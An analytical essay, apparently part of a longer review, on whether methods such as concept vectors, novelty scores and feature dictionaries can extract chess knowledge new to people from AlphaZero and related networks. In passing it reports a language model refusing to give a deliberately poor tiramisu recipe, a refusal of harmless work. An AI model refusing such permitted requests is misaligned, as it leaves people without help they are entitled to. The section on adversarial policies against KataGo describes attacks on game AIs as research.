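An older approach writes ideas as logical rules. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) turned seven known patterns, including forks, pins and discovered checks, into rules that suggest moves. A program called PAL had learned these patterns from examples in the early 1990s. The fork rule, for example, suggests moves that attack the king and another piece at the same time.

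They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games and measured how much worse the suggested moves were than an engine's best moves. Five of the seven rules did better than choosing moves at random when the engine was a network that imitates a near-beginner, but all seven did worse than random when it was Stockfish.

The comparison with random moves is a bit unfair because each rule applies only in certain positions, whereas the random choices covered all of them. A mistake may also do more damage in a position where a fork or check is possible. Still, the rules have an obvious weakness, which is that they detect a possible fork without testing whether it is any good. BinProp partly avoids this problem by using positions several moves later and checking its motifs against an engine's evaluations. If much of AlphaZero's knowledge concerns when a familiar idea applies, a readable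 description of the idea will often leave out the valuable part.

### Does studying play hide what is new?

Schut and colleagues object that people who study a program's games see them through their own concepts. *Game Changer* gives this some support, since its themes are outposts, activity, sacrifices and attacks on the king, which players had all discussed long before AlphaZero. The objection may apply even more strongly to BinProp, because its language models presumably learned about chess from human writing.

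The objection is weaker against the Go professionals, who could absorb a program's habits over thousands of hours and use them without putting them into words.

It also applies in part to Schut and colleagues' method. The grandmasters in their study saw positions, AlphaZero's moves and its main lines, much as a reader of *Game Changer* does, but no activations or concept vectors. The activations only helped to select the positions, and the first step of that selection didn't need them because it only compared the moves that two versions of AlphaZero chose.

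The activations add a way to group positions. AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 would surprise most players, but they might not recognize other positions where the same idea applies. If a concept vector can find those positions, a player could learn something from the whole group that she would miss by studying each one separately. That would be an advantage over studying play, and an experiment can test for it.

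### A fair comparison

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with people. The nearest published comparison is between BinProp and Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, a method by Jaechang Kim and colleagues that uses 21 probes on Leela Chess Zero's network. The commentary method ranks the probed concepts and gives the top five to a language model to write the commentary. Press and Golubev had Fable 5 use both methods on their test positions. The commentary method scored 5.1 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent for BinProp and 3.1 per cent for asking the model directly.

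BinProp clearly won on its own test, but this result is only weak evidence about concept extraction. The 21 probes test for concepts that people had already defined, so they could not have found a new one. The commentary was also at a disadvantage, because Fable 5 had to translate it into true-or-false programs, and the commentary scored zero if none of those programs passed two checks. Schut and colleagues compared concept prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but only when teaching a network. They had no second group of grandmasters to compare with the first.

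A fair test would start with one pool of positions in which AlphaZero's move surprises strong players. One group of players would study positions that share a concept vector. A second would study positions that a grandmaster had grouped by theme after looking only at the moves and analysis, and a third would study a random mixture. All three groups would see the same kind of solution and have the same amount of time. The experiment suggested for the sceptic compared prototypes only with a mixture, so this test adds a comparison with the grandmaster's grouping.

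Each group would probably do best on positions like the ones it had studied, so the researchers should also test all the players on a common set, chosen before anyone sorts the pool. If the players taught with concept vectors did better on this set than those taught by theme, the activations would have contributed something that an expert couldn't get from play. If the two groups did equally well, and both beat the players taught with the random mixture, grouping would help but there would be little reason to examine the network's internals.

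Such a test would need many more people than Schut and colleagues had. Each group would have to give about 390 answers for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in correct answers, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That means 32 or 33 players per group solving twelve puzzles each, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same player tend to be similar. There are too few world champions for this, but titled players below grandmaster level would do for a first attempt. An idea new to grandmasters is probably new to these players too, although they might find it harder to learn.

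## Are the extracted concepts new to people?

A player can learn something useful from AlphaZero that other players have long known. Schut and colleagues started their search from moves that AlphaZero learned late in its training, but a program can be late to learn something that people already know. To show that their concepts were new to people in general, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games, first to choose which layers to search and then to filter the concept vectors. They also collected comments from the grandmasters who studied the positions.

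### Counting directions

Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and grandmaster games, and ran AlphaZero's network on all of them. For each layer, they put the activations into two matrices, one per source, with one row per position. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two.

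| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than human games (about 5 per cent), and at layer 23 they span 227 more (about 3.5 per cent). The difference almost disappears in layers 20 and 21, which belong to the value branch. Schut and colleagues treat the number of dimensions, or rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and conclude that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack.

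The difference in rank is a very loose proxy for new concepts. Layer 19 consists of 256 grids with one number for each square, so a single property that can occur anywhere on the board might account for up to 64 directions. Seven such properties could explain the extra 412 dimensions. But a new combination of familiar concepts might add nothing to the rank, because a weighted sum of two directions lies in the space they already span. The ranks also don't show how far the two spaces overlap. AlphaZero's games must contain at least 412 dimensions that human games lack, but human games may also contain some that AlphaZero's lack.

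Schut and colleagues use the input ranks to check whether the difference in the later layers arises only because AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. Those games tend to be longer, for instance, which could add variety. But the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human ones, so the researchers infer that something else causes the difference.

This is a weaker control than it seems. Six types of piece in two colours can stand on 64 squares, which makes 768 combinations, or 736 after removing the 32 that would put a pawn on the first or last row. Ranks of 728 and 730 are close to that maximum. (The input also has room for seven earlier positions, which would have pushed the rank far higher, so the researchers seem to have left them out.) Almost any large collection of games will have nearly every piece on nearly every square at some point, so one collection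 could be much more varied than another without having a higher input rank.

AlphaZero's network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may respond in more varied ways to positions like those it trained on. Researchers could check this by repeating the count with games played by an early, weak version of AlphaZero. If those games also had a higher rank than grandmaster games, superhuman knowledge would explain little of the difference. Researchers could also draw several samples of human games to see how much the rank varies by chance.

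### The novelty score

The rank compares two whole collections of games. Schut and colleagues judge a single concept vector v by whether it is easier to rebuild from directions found in AlphaZero's games or in human games.

They get these directions by singular value decomposition, which turns each matrix into a set of directions that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The directions come in order, starting with those along which the activations are largest. Call the first k directions from human games h₁ to hₖ and the first k from AlphaZero's games a₁ to aₖ. The novelty score is the error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from the human directions, minus the error left with AlphaZero's:

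min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

This is simpler than it looks. Because the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the best coefficient for hᵢ is just hᵢ · v, and the error that remains is ‖v‖² − Σ(hᵢ · v)². The same holds for AlphaZero's directions. The ‖v‖² terms cancel when we subtract one error from the other, which leaves

novelty score = Σ(aᵢ · v)² − Σ(hᵢ · v)²

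Each sum is the squared length of v's projection onto one set of directions, so the score measures how much more of v lies in AlphaZero's space than in the human one.

Suppose a layer has only three activations and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. If the human directions are the first and second axes, they capture 0.6² = 0.36 of v's squared length. If AlphaZero's directions are the first and third axes, they capture 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The score is the difference, 0.64, and all of it comes from the third axis, which isn't one of the human directions.

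The published formula has a mistake in its labels. Schut and colleagues write each matrix as Z = UΣVᵀ, with positions as rows, and take their directions from the columns of U. Those columns have 17,184 entries, one for each position, but v has 16,384, one for each activation, so v can't be rebuilt from them. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the calculation as printed would not run. Anyone repeating the work would need to use the columns of V instead, or transpose the matrices first.

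The two spaces have different ranks, so using every available direction would favour AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues therefore use the same number of directions, k, from each space, and they accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error at every k they try.

About 73 per cent of the teachable concepts passed, but this may partly reflect how their vectors were found. Each set of k directions captures the same share of a random vector on average, so a random vector would pass at any single k about half the time, and at every k less often than that. The concept vectors aren't random, because Schut and colleagues fitted them to activations from searches of AlphaZero's own games, using a method that favours activations that vary a lot in those searches. Even a vector for a familiar concept might be easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games if it was found there. Researchers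 could measure this bias by fitting vectors to human games in the same way and scoring them too. If most of those vectors came out as "human" whatever they represented, the score would mainly reflect which games a vector came from.

### What the human directions leave out

A more basic problem is that the "human" directions are AlphaZero's activations on positions that people reached. The calculation doesn't include what the players understood about those positions, so the directions don't directly contain human knowledge.

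A known idea can therefore score as new if it is rare. Club players know that promoting a pawn to a bishop instead of a queen is occasionally right, but a sample of 17,184 positions might not contain an example. If the third axis in the worked example stood for this idea, v would still score 0.64, even though beginners' books cover it. The defensive set-up named after Kling and Horwitz could also score as new, because endgame books discuss it but few games reach it.

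Conversely, a concept can score as old even though no person has ever thought of it. Suppose grandmasters have reached a certain type of position thousands of times and always overlooked the same plan. AlphaZero's network may still detect the plan when it receives those positions from human games. The activations for the plan then become part of the human directions, so the concept scores as old.

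This second mistake matters more because it affects the kind of novelty that Schut and colleagues consider most likely, a new judgement about when a known concept matters. The score may also miss new combinations of known concepts, because if v is a weighted sum of directions that human games already contain, those directions can rebuild it perfectly. The score is best suited to finding a feature that human games hardly ever produce, but it doesn't show whether people know about it.

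Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective. They point out that a complex concept will usually be related to known ones, such as sacrificing material, and that describing it in words will make it sound familiar because the words already have meanings. They introduced the score to avoid these difficulties. The score is repeatable, but someone still has to look at the chess to find out whether the idea is new.

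### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

The example that Schut and colleagues analyse most closely comes from the opening. The grandmaster wanted to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Both players have made one extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

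In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, this small difference decides the game. Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to attack by a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, giving up the queen (worth nine points on the usual scale) for a knight and a bishop (worth six together). White gets no immediate checkmate or other quick reward and just continues to bring out pieces. Black's king is vulnerable and White is better if the pawn is on h6, but White's position is lost if the pawn is on h7.

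Schut and colleagues write in their preprint that provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop "is not new and arises in human play". The part that may be new is the planned queen sacrifice. But the sacrifice doesn't appear in the main analysis printed with the puzzle. There, Black exchanges knights at once, before pushing the pawn to h6, and White ends up slightly better with the queen still on the board. The case for novelty in this puzzle therefore depends on a side line that Black can avoid.

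Sacrificing a queen for long-term compensation isn't a new idea either, though it is rare. Combining it with the provocation on h6, or recognising that such a quiet position calls for either idea, may be new. Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the journal article that the concept uses elements "individually known in other contexts" and write that the novelty lies in applying them together in these positions.

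Calculation could also explain the grandmaster's choice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post by a chess blogger on Lichess, argues that people often know a concept and even notice it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. In this line, the provocation is justified only if White sees, four moves in advance, that White can leave the queen to be captured. On this reading, the grandmaster knew the concept but did not calculate as deeply as AlphaZero.

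Researchers could easily test this reading on players who haven't seen the puzzle by showing them the position just after Black's knight reaches g4, with the pawn on h6, and asking for White's move. If most strong players gave up the queen, they would evidently have the idea already and only fail to foresee the chance to use it. If most rejected the sacrifice even then, AlphaZero's judgement of the resulting position would be a better candidate for new knowledge.

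The same concept produced a puzzle in which AlphaZero prepares to advance the b-pawn two squares even though White's king is behind it on b1. The advance goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe, and in one line it gives up the pawn. According to the preprint, "the more general rules here are discarded based on concrete analysis". That sounds more like calculation overriding a rule than a new rule.

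### What the grandmasters said

Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters often found novel elements in AlphaZero's ideas. The preprint quotes several of the grandmasters' comments at greater length, so readers can see what each comment was about.

| Comment | What the grandmaster was describing |
|---|---|
| "clever" | Provoking the pawn to h6, which makes a later pawn push by Black less effective |
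| "something new" | Developing a bishop to b4 in a position where another plan was "more natural" |
| "not natural" | Advancing the b-pawn with White's king behind it |
| "a very nice idea which is quite hard to spot" | A short tactical sequence that makes it safe to keep the queens on the board |
| "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective" | A quiet pawn move that protects White's advantage, where the grandmaster had chosen a sacrifice |

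Only one of these comments describes anything as new, and that is a single bishop move in one opening position. "Clever" refers to the provocation on h6, which the researchers say is not new, and the grandmaster's printed comment doesn't mention the queen sacrifice. "Not natural" means that a move goes against a player's habits, which may be true of a move he knows well. The last comment is direct evidence against novelty in that puzzle.

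The bishop move to b4 is some evidence that the concepts are new. AlphaZero follows it by exchanging the bishop for a knight, although players usually try to keep both bishops, and in some lines it then advances its kingside pawns before its king is safe. A grandmaster who has studied openings all his life is well placed to notice that this is unusual. But the grandmasters commented after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and they knew the moves were AlphaZero's. People who expect to learn something new from a famous program may be more likely to think they have. The researchers also chose which comments to print.

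This evidence is much stronger for new combinations of known ideas, and new judgements about when to use them, than for new concepts. Such combinations and judgements would still be useful, since AlphaZero's advances of the rook's pawn were new only in this sense and professionals seem to have learned from them. Showing that AlphaZero has concepts outside human knowledge would take stronger evidence, because a strong player can describe each step of these plans in familiar terms and be surprised only by where they occur.

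### New to people but wrong

A judgement that only a machine makes may be a mistake rather than new knowledge. The extraction method finds whatever the network represents and acts on, whether or not it is true. Even superhuman Go programs can be badly wrong.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo, which they describe as the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its search it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

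The best-known adversary wins with a "cyclic attack". It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually doesn't react until it is too late. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million simulations (called visits) per move. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being good at Go in general.

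Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn to exploit the same weakness and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer. People can easily learn that a ring of stones can be captured, so this is a clearer example of H−M (knowledge that people have and the machine lacks) than the drawn chess position discussed earlier.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

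| Defence | How new adversaries did |
|---|---|
| Self-play from hand-picked ring positions | A cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | The last attacker won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, and a separately trained one won 81 per cent at 512 visits |
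| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | Cyclic attacks still beat it |

The defended networks became good at stopping the attacks they had trained on, and attacks usually work less well when the program searches more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with the 65 per cent win rate won only 27 per cent of its games when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits. But in these 2024 tests, no defence held up against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. One new adversary, which didn't use rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason and won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits.

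A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo either almost has the right concept, with one or two bugs that further training could fix, or has a huge number of separate errors. The results of Tseng and colleagues fit neither explanation neatly. Most of the successful attacks are variations on the ring, which suggests one missing idea rather than many unrelated errors. But training on some rings didn't protect the networks against slightly different ones, so the missing idea isn't a small bug either. People find all the variations about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots has little chance to discover them.

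This creates a problem for the two filters that Schut and colleagues use, because a mistaken judgement could pass both for the same reasons that a discovery would. For example, a vector extracted from KataGo might represent its mistaken confidence in rings. A weaker version of KataGo could learn this judgement from the stronger one, so the vector would pass a teachability test, which only measures agreement with the teacher. The vector might also score as novel, since people would seldom play into such positions.

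Schut and colleagues screened the puzzles they showed to grandmasters. They had AlphaZero play against itself from each position and kept the position only if the results matched the network's evaluation. They also rejected positions in which the predicted result changed along the printed lines. These checks catch ordinary evaluation errors, but both depend on AlphaZero, so they could miss a mistake it makes for both sides. Checking the moves with a very different engine would be safer.

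The Go results don't show that any of the extracted chess concepts are false. The adversaries steer KataGo into positions it would seldom reach by itself, whereas the chess prototypes come from AlphaZero's own games, the kind of play it has trained on most. Chess engines can also check a forcing line such as the queen sacrifice quite reliably. The risk of accepting a false concept is greater in fields where nobody can check the answer independently.

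### Stronger tests of novelty

The simplest improvement would be to hide the positions' sources from the experts. Researchers could mix AlphaZero's prototypes with positions from strong human games in which the best move was equally hard to find. Experts would review each position's moves and analysis and say whether they had seen the idea before. They should also have to name a game, book or lesson where it appeared, because otherwise a move that merely surprised them might count as new.

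Several experts would have to judge each idea, because nobody remembers everything. If an expert recognises a known idea 70 per cent of the time, one expert would wrongly call 30 out of 100 known ideas new. Three experts judging independently would all make that mistake on fewer than three of the 100.

A search of annotated games would cover more than any panel could remember. For the puzzle with the bishop, researchers could look for earlier games in which White provokes the pawn to h6, retreats to e3 and later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces. One clear precedent would show that the combination wasn't new. Annotations are especially useful because they record ideas that players considered and rejected, which the moves don't show. The novelty score misses these ideas because it uses only positions. Failing to find a precedent would be weaker evidence that the combination was new,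 because it is hard to write a search for an idea that nobody can yet describe precisely.

Researchers could also test whether a network that imitates people represents the concept. They could use the concept vector to label positions as examples or non-examples, then train a probe to predict those labels from the activations of a network such as Maia-3, which learned from human games. If the probe did much better with those activations than with the raw board, the distinction probably helps to predict human moves, which would suggest that players already use it in some form. This test comes closer to measuring what people know than examining AlphaZero's activations on human games does.

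Researchers could test the novelty score on a past change in human chess. Players seem to have changed how they use the rook's pawn after seeing AlphaZero's games. Researchers could fit a vector to AlphaZero's rook-pawn attacks and compute its novelty score twice, once against human games from before 2017 and once against recent ones. A useful measure should give a clearly higher score against the older games. If the two scores were about the same, the measure would have failed to detect one of the few new ideas whose arrival in human chess we can roughly date.

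## Can people recognise and name an unfamiliar concept?

Even if a concept vector represents something that no player knows, someone still has to work out what it means from 16,384 numbers and a set of chess positions. People look for what the positions have in common using the ideas they already have, so they name what they recognise and tend to dismiss the rest as noise. Label-free methods were meant to avoid relying on human vocabulary, but this last step can still filter out concepts that people have no words for.

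When CIGOL, the rule-learning program from the 1980s, invented its relation "p39", the user could rename it "adjacent" because people already had that concept. If the relation had been unfamiliar, the user would have had only the name "p39" and a list of examples.

Recognising a concept and naming it are different abilities. A player recognises a concept if she can tell new examples of it from positions that only look similar. She can name it if she can describe it well enough for someone else to recognise it.

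### Feature dictionaries

Schut and colleagues looked for one concept vector at a time. A feature dictionary breaks a network's activations down into many directions at once, without labels or a search tree. McGrath and colleagues tried an early method of this kind, non-negative matrix factorisation, on AlphaZero in their 2022 study. Suppose each row of a matrix Z holds the activations for one position. In its standard form, the method looks for a matrix F, whose rows are a small number of directions, and a matrix A, which lists how much of each direction every position contains:

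minimise ‖Z − AF‖² such that no entry of A or F is negative

Non-negative matrix factorisation suits AlphaZero because the network's layers set all negative numbers to zero. McGrath and colleagues used it to find several directions, or factors, that people could interpret, but they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. The unexplained factors may represent knowledge that only the machine has, but they may also be mixtures of familiar concepts or depend on how many factors the researchers chose to extract.

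Sparse autoencoders are a more recent method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns the activations z into a list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds z from them:

f = max(0, Ez + e)

minimise the average of ‖z − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and training sets D, E and e. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, a sparsity penalty, pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features for each position. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

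The toy network from the discussion of probing shows what the penalty does. Its two activations mix the extra pawn with u, the feature that nobody has described. If we insist on a perfect reconstruction of its four kinds of position, the best dictionary depends on how many directions we allow:

| Directions allowed | What the features track | Sum of strengths over the four kinds of position |
|---|---|---|
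| 2 | Two mixtures of the pawn and u | 8.0 |
| 3 | The extra pawn, the presence of u, and the absence of u | 6.8 |
| 4 | Each kind of position separately | 6.5 |

With three directions, the autoencoder isolates u without labels, which no probe could do. With two, it blends u with the pawn, and with four, it splits both concepts into pieces. In a real layer, nobody knows the right number of directions, so a feature that looks unfamiliar may be a blend or a fragment of familiar ideas. Even with the ideal dictionary, the researcher learns only that some feature is active in half of the positions, and she still has to work out what u is.

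### Grading a dictionary against known concepts

Researchers need a way to judge the quality of a dictionary of features. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues graded dictionaries for chess and Othello by how well their features recovered known properties of the board. That year, Yoann Poupart applied contrastive autoencoders to chess plans, which are closer to the dynamic concepts that Schut and colleagues were looking for.

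Grading against known properties is a sensible check that a method works at all, since a dictionary that can't find the knights shouldn't be trusted to find subtler concepts. But finding a new concept can't raise this kind of grade. If "extra pawn" is the only known property in the toy network, the dictionary with three directions gets full marks because one of its features tracks the pawn exactly, and it would get the same marks if its other two features were useless. When the number of features is limited, a dictionary that drops u to make room for another known property even gets a higher grade.

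Researchers could avoid this problem by using a grade that needs no labels. They could replace the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network plays. The toy network's value estimate depends partly on u, so using a dictionary without u would make that estimate noticeably less accurate. A dictionary that contained u would score better even before anyone understood u, but so would one that contained u only in a blend.

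### Features on single squares

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, and reports a feature dictionary for it. The network processes the board as 64 separate squares, so a researcher can see which position and which square activate a feature.

The researchers trained a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. It covered the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers and produced 8,192 features. They wrote a short description of each of the first 20 features in each layer, based on the positions and squares that activated it most strongly. These features should be close to a random sample because their order is arbitrary.

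Many of the network's features correspond to forks and pins, with the strongest activations on the squares involved. Others are familiar to players but more specific than most textbook concepts. One responds to an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. Another responds to an enemy pawn in the corner that stands in front of one of the player's pawns and shelters the enemy king. Monroe and colleagues found that some features made no sense from the positions alone but became clear once they knew which square activated the feature. An unexplained feature may therefore be a familiar idea that researchers have displayed badly.

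Of the 38 descriptions they print, six are "Not interpretable" and one is "Not fully interpretable", which leaves 31 features with a meaning. This rate is high partly because of which layers they studied. They chose these two because they had limited computing power and because preliminary work suggested that these layers contained the most interpretable features. The choice therefore favoured features that people have words for, even before anyone wrote a description.

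Naming can also lose distinctions between features. Two features in the fourth layer are described as responding to "a square contested by both friendly and enemy pawns" and a "square controlled by both friendly and enemy pawns". The transcoder separates these features, but their English descriptions are nearly the same. The descriptions are not enough to tell whether the difference is trivial, since dictionaries often split one concept into several features, or whether it matters to the network and has no common name.

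Two other features have descriptions that join two things with "or", such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Such a feature may mix unrelated things, or it may represent a single concept in the network that people see as two. An unfamiliar concept could look like this to someone who had only existing terms to describe it.

Monroe and colleagues report no test of their descriptions. It is easy to find a description that fits a feature's strongest activations, because these examples are often more alike than the rest. In a fair test, a player would read the description and then mark the squares where she expects the feature to be active on a set of new boards, some with weak activations and some with none. The boards with no activation matter most, because a description such as "a square controlled by the player's bishop" might fit every strong example and also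 hundreds of squares where the feature is inactive.

The descriptions may leave out much of what the network computes. The researchers give the transcoder's sparsity as 0.90. If this means that 90 per cent of the features are inactive at a time, roughly 800 are active on a typical square, and a person who understood three or four of them would know little about what the network was computing there.

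Maia-3 learned from human games, so these features are weak evidence about what a self-taught program has learned. An unnamed feature that helps predict human moves probably reflects something people already respond to. Finding it would still be interesting, since players could then name something they do without noticing, but it would not be machine-unique knowledge. The same analysis of a self-play network would be more relevant to M−H, especially in the layers where the features are hardest to name.

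### Placing a new concept among old ones

Schut and colleagues tried to explain each new concept by fitting a graph that connects its vector to those of known concepts. The known concepts come from Stockfish's evaluation and from sets of puzzles on strategic themes. Each link has a direction and a weight that depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

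They give the graph for the concept behind the puzzles with the provoked pawn on h6 and the advance of the b-pawn in front of White's king. The graph links this concept mainly to space (how much of the board a player controls) and recapture. The link from the new concept to White's space is positive, which they explain by saying that the plans gain space. The link from space to the new concept is negative, and they suggest that a player with little space has more to gain. Recapture has positive links in both directions, perhaps because the plans often win back material a few moves later.

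Their preprint includes a second graph, for a concept that involves playing for space and activity while behind in material. In this graph, the concept has a positive link from rook activity and a negative link to king safety. In one puzzle for this concept, White is a pawn down and pushes the pawns in front of the king. In another, White leaves the king in the centre and advances a pawn on the far side of the board.

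These links are useful as a first orientation. A player who reads that a plan gives up king safety for active rooks knows roughly what to look for. But every concept in the graph other than the new one is a human concept, so the graph can only describe the new concept in old terms. We can write the concept vector as

v = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + r

where the c's are vectors for known concepts and r is whatever they can't reproduce. If the concept contains a new ingredient, it should be in r, and links to space and recapture don't describe r at all. Researchers could at least report its size. If r were close to zero, the concept would be a combination of known ones. If r were large, they would know that the graph had left out most of the concept, although r could also be noise.

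The explanations are also rather flexible. Schut and colleagues explained the negative link from space, but a positive one would have been just as easy to explain, because a player with more space often finds it easier to gain more. Space and recapture are relevant to many chess plans. A simple control would be to fit the same graph for random vectors and for the other extracted concepts. If space and recapture ranked highest for those as well, we would learn little from them about this concept in particular.

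The written descriptions have the same problem. Schut and colleagues describe the first concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses, both for strategic ends and to prevent the opponent's plans. This description would fit a large share of good chess moves, so a player couldn't use it to tell the concept's prototypes from other positions. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what the examples have in common, or why they form a distinct concept for AlphaZero.

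### Coining new words

Been Kim earlier suggested that people may need a new language for machine knowledge. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a more definite proposal. They argue that researchers should coin words for machine concepts instead of borrowing the nearest human ones. Chess players similarly developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" through shared games and long discussion.

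One of Hewitt and colleagues' reasons for giving machine concepts new names is that a borrowed human word hides differences. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with the M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. By the same reasoning, "king-safety_M" would be a safer name than "king safety" for a feature in a chess network. Pálsson and Björnsson found, for example, that Stockfish's network evaluates attacks on the king differently from the old hand-written formula.

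Hewitt and colleagues also think that words encourage a useful level of detail. A network's full calculation is too detailed to help anyone, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague. A word stays in use only if it applies often enough to be worth learning and is still specific enough to be informative. This resembles the compressibility argument about when a concept is worth learning.

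One objection to coining new words is that people can describe anything new with a longer phrase made of existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be right, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, whereas someone who has the word "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their reply shows that new words are convenient, but not that people need them to understand a machine concept. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

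To show how a new word might work, they added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers collected prompts containing the new word w, each with a preferred response and a rejected one, and trained only the embedding of w:

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here E_w is the embedding, x is the prompt, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, and L is small when the model favours the chosen response. Training changes only E_w, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

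In one trial, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never met the length requirements in the test, but with the new word it met them much more often. Another new word stood for variety. Without this word, when the researchers asked Gemma to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number in 100 guesses, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. With the word, its guesses were much more varied.

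Both of these words convey a human concept to the machine. Only one trial went from machine to human, the direction that matters for unfamiliar concepts. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so that it would stand for the qualities Gemma scores highly. Responses averaged 3.8 when the prompt asked for something "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses.

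The word worked with "not", which is impressive because the researchers hadn't trained it that way. But people learned fairly little from it. The gap in scores is modest, and Hewitt and colleagues describe what they saw in ordinary English, as effusive and rich language on one side and refusals on the other. The method also shares a weakness with the search for concept vectors. A word trained on chosen and rejected responses can end up representing every difference between them, just as a vector fitted to good and bad lines of play can end up meaning "good for the player".

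### Trying new words in chess

Hewitt and colleagues ran all three trials on a language model and used chess and Go only as examples. AlphaZero doesn't take sentences as input, so their method wouldn't work on it directly. A similar method might work on Maia-3, which receives each player's rating as a learned embedding. Monroe and colleagues point out that the same design could represent an individual player's style. Researchers could add an embedding for a concept and train only that embedding to make Maia-3 play AlphaZero's moves on the concept's prototypes.

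A player could then switch the concept on and off in any position and see which moves changed. People learn ordinary words by hearing them used in many situations, and this is closer to that than reading a definition is. If switching on the concept improved Maia-3's moves equally in all kinds of positions, the player would also learn that the embedding had captured little more than general playing strength.

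### Are examples enough?

Some researchers may see no need for names. Chess teachers routinely give students sets of puzzles on a theme, and students learn to play the theme by solving them. Schut and colleagues used prototypes for this reason, and also to avoid the risk that a poor description could point the grandmasters towards the wrong idea. The Go professionals who studied superhuman programs probably learned mostly from examples too.

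This is a good argument that names aren't necessary for learning. But a chess teacher usually knows what the theme is, and can tell when a student has solved a puzzle for the wrong reason. Nobody can do this with an unnamed concept. Two players might study the same four positions, take away different ideas, and both improve. Names also help a discovery spread. A player who has learned something unnamed can pass on the examples, but the next player has to work out the idea again, and neither of them can easily search old games or books for it.

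Researchers could test whether players recognise a concept without asking them to name it. A player would study some prototypes of the concept and then see 20 pairs of new positions. Each pair would contain another prototype and a position that was similar in material, difficulty and stage of the game. She would choose the position she thought belonged with the prototypes she had studied. Someone who was guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

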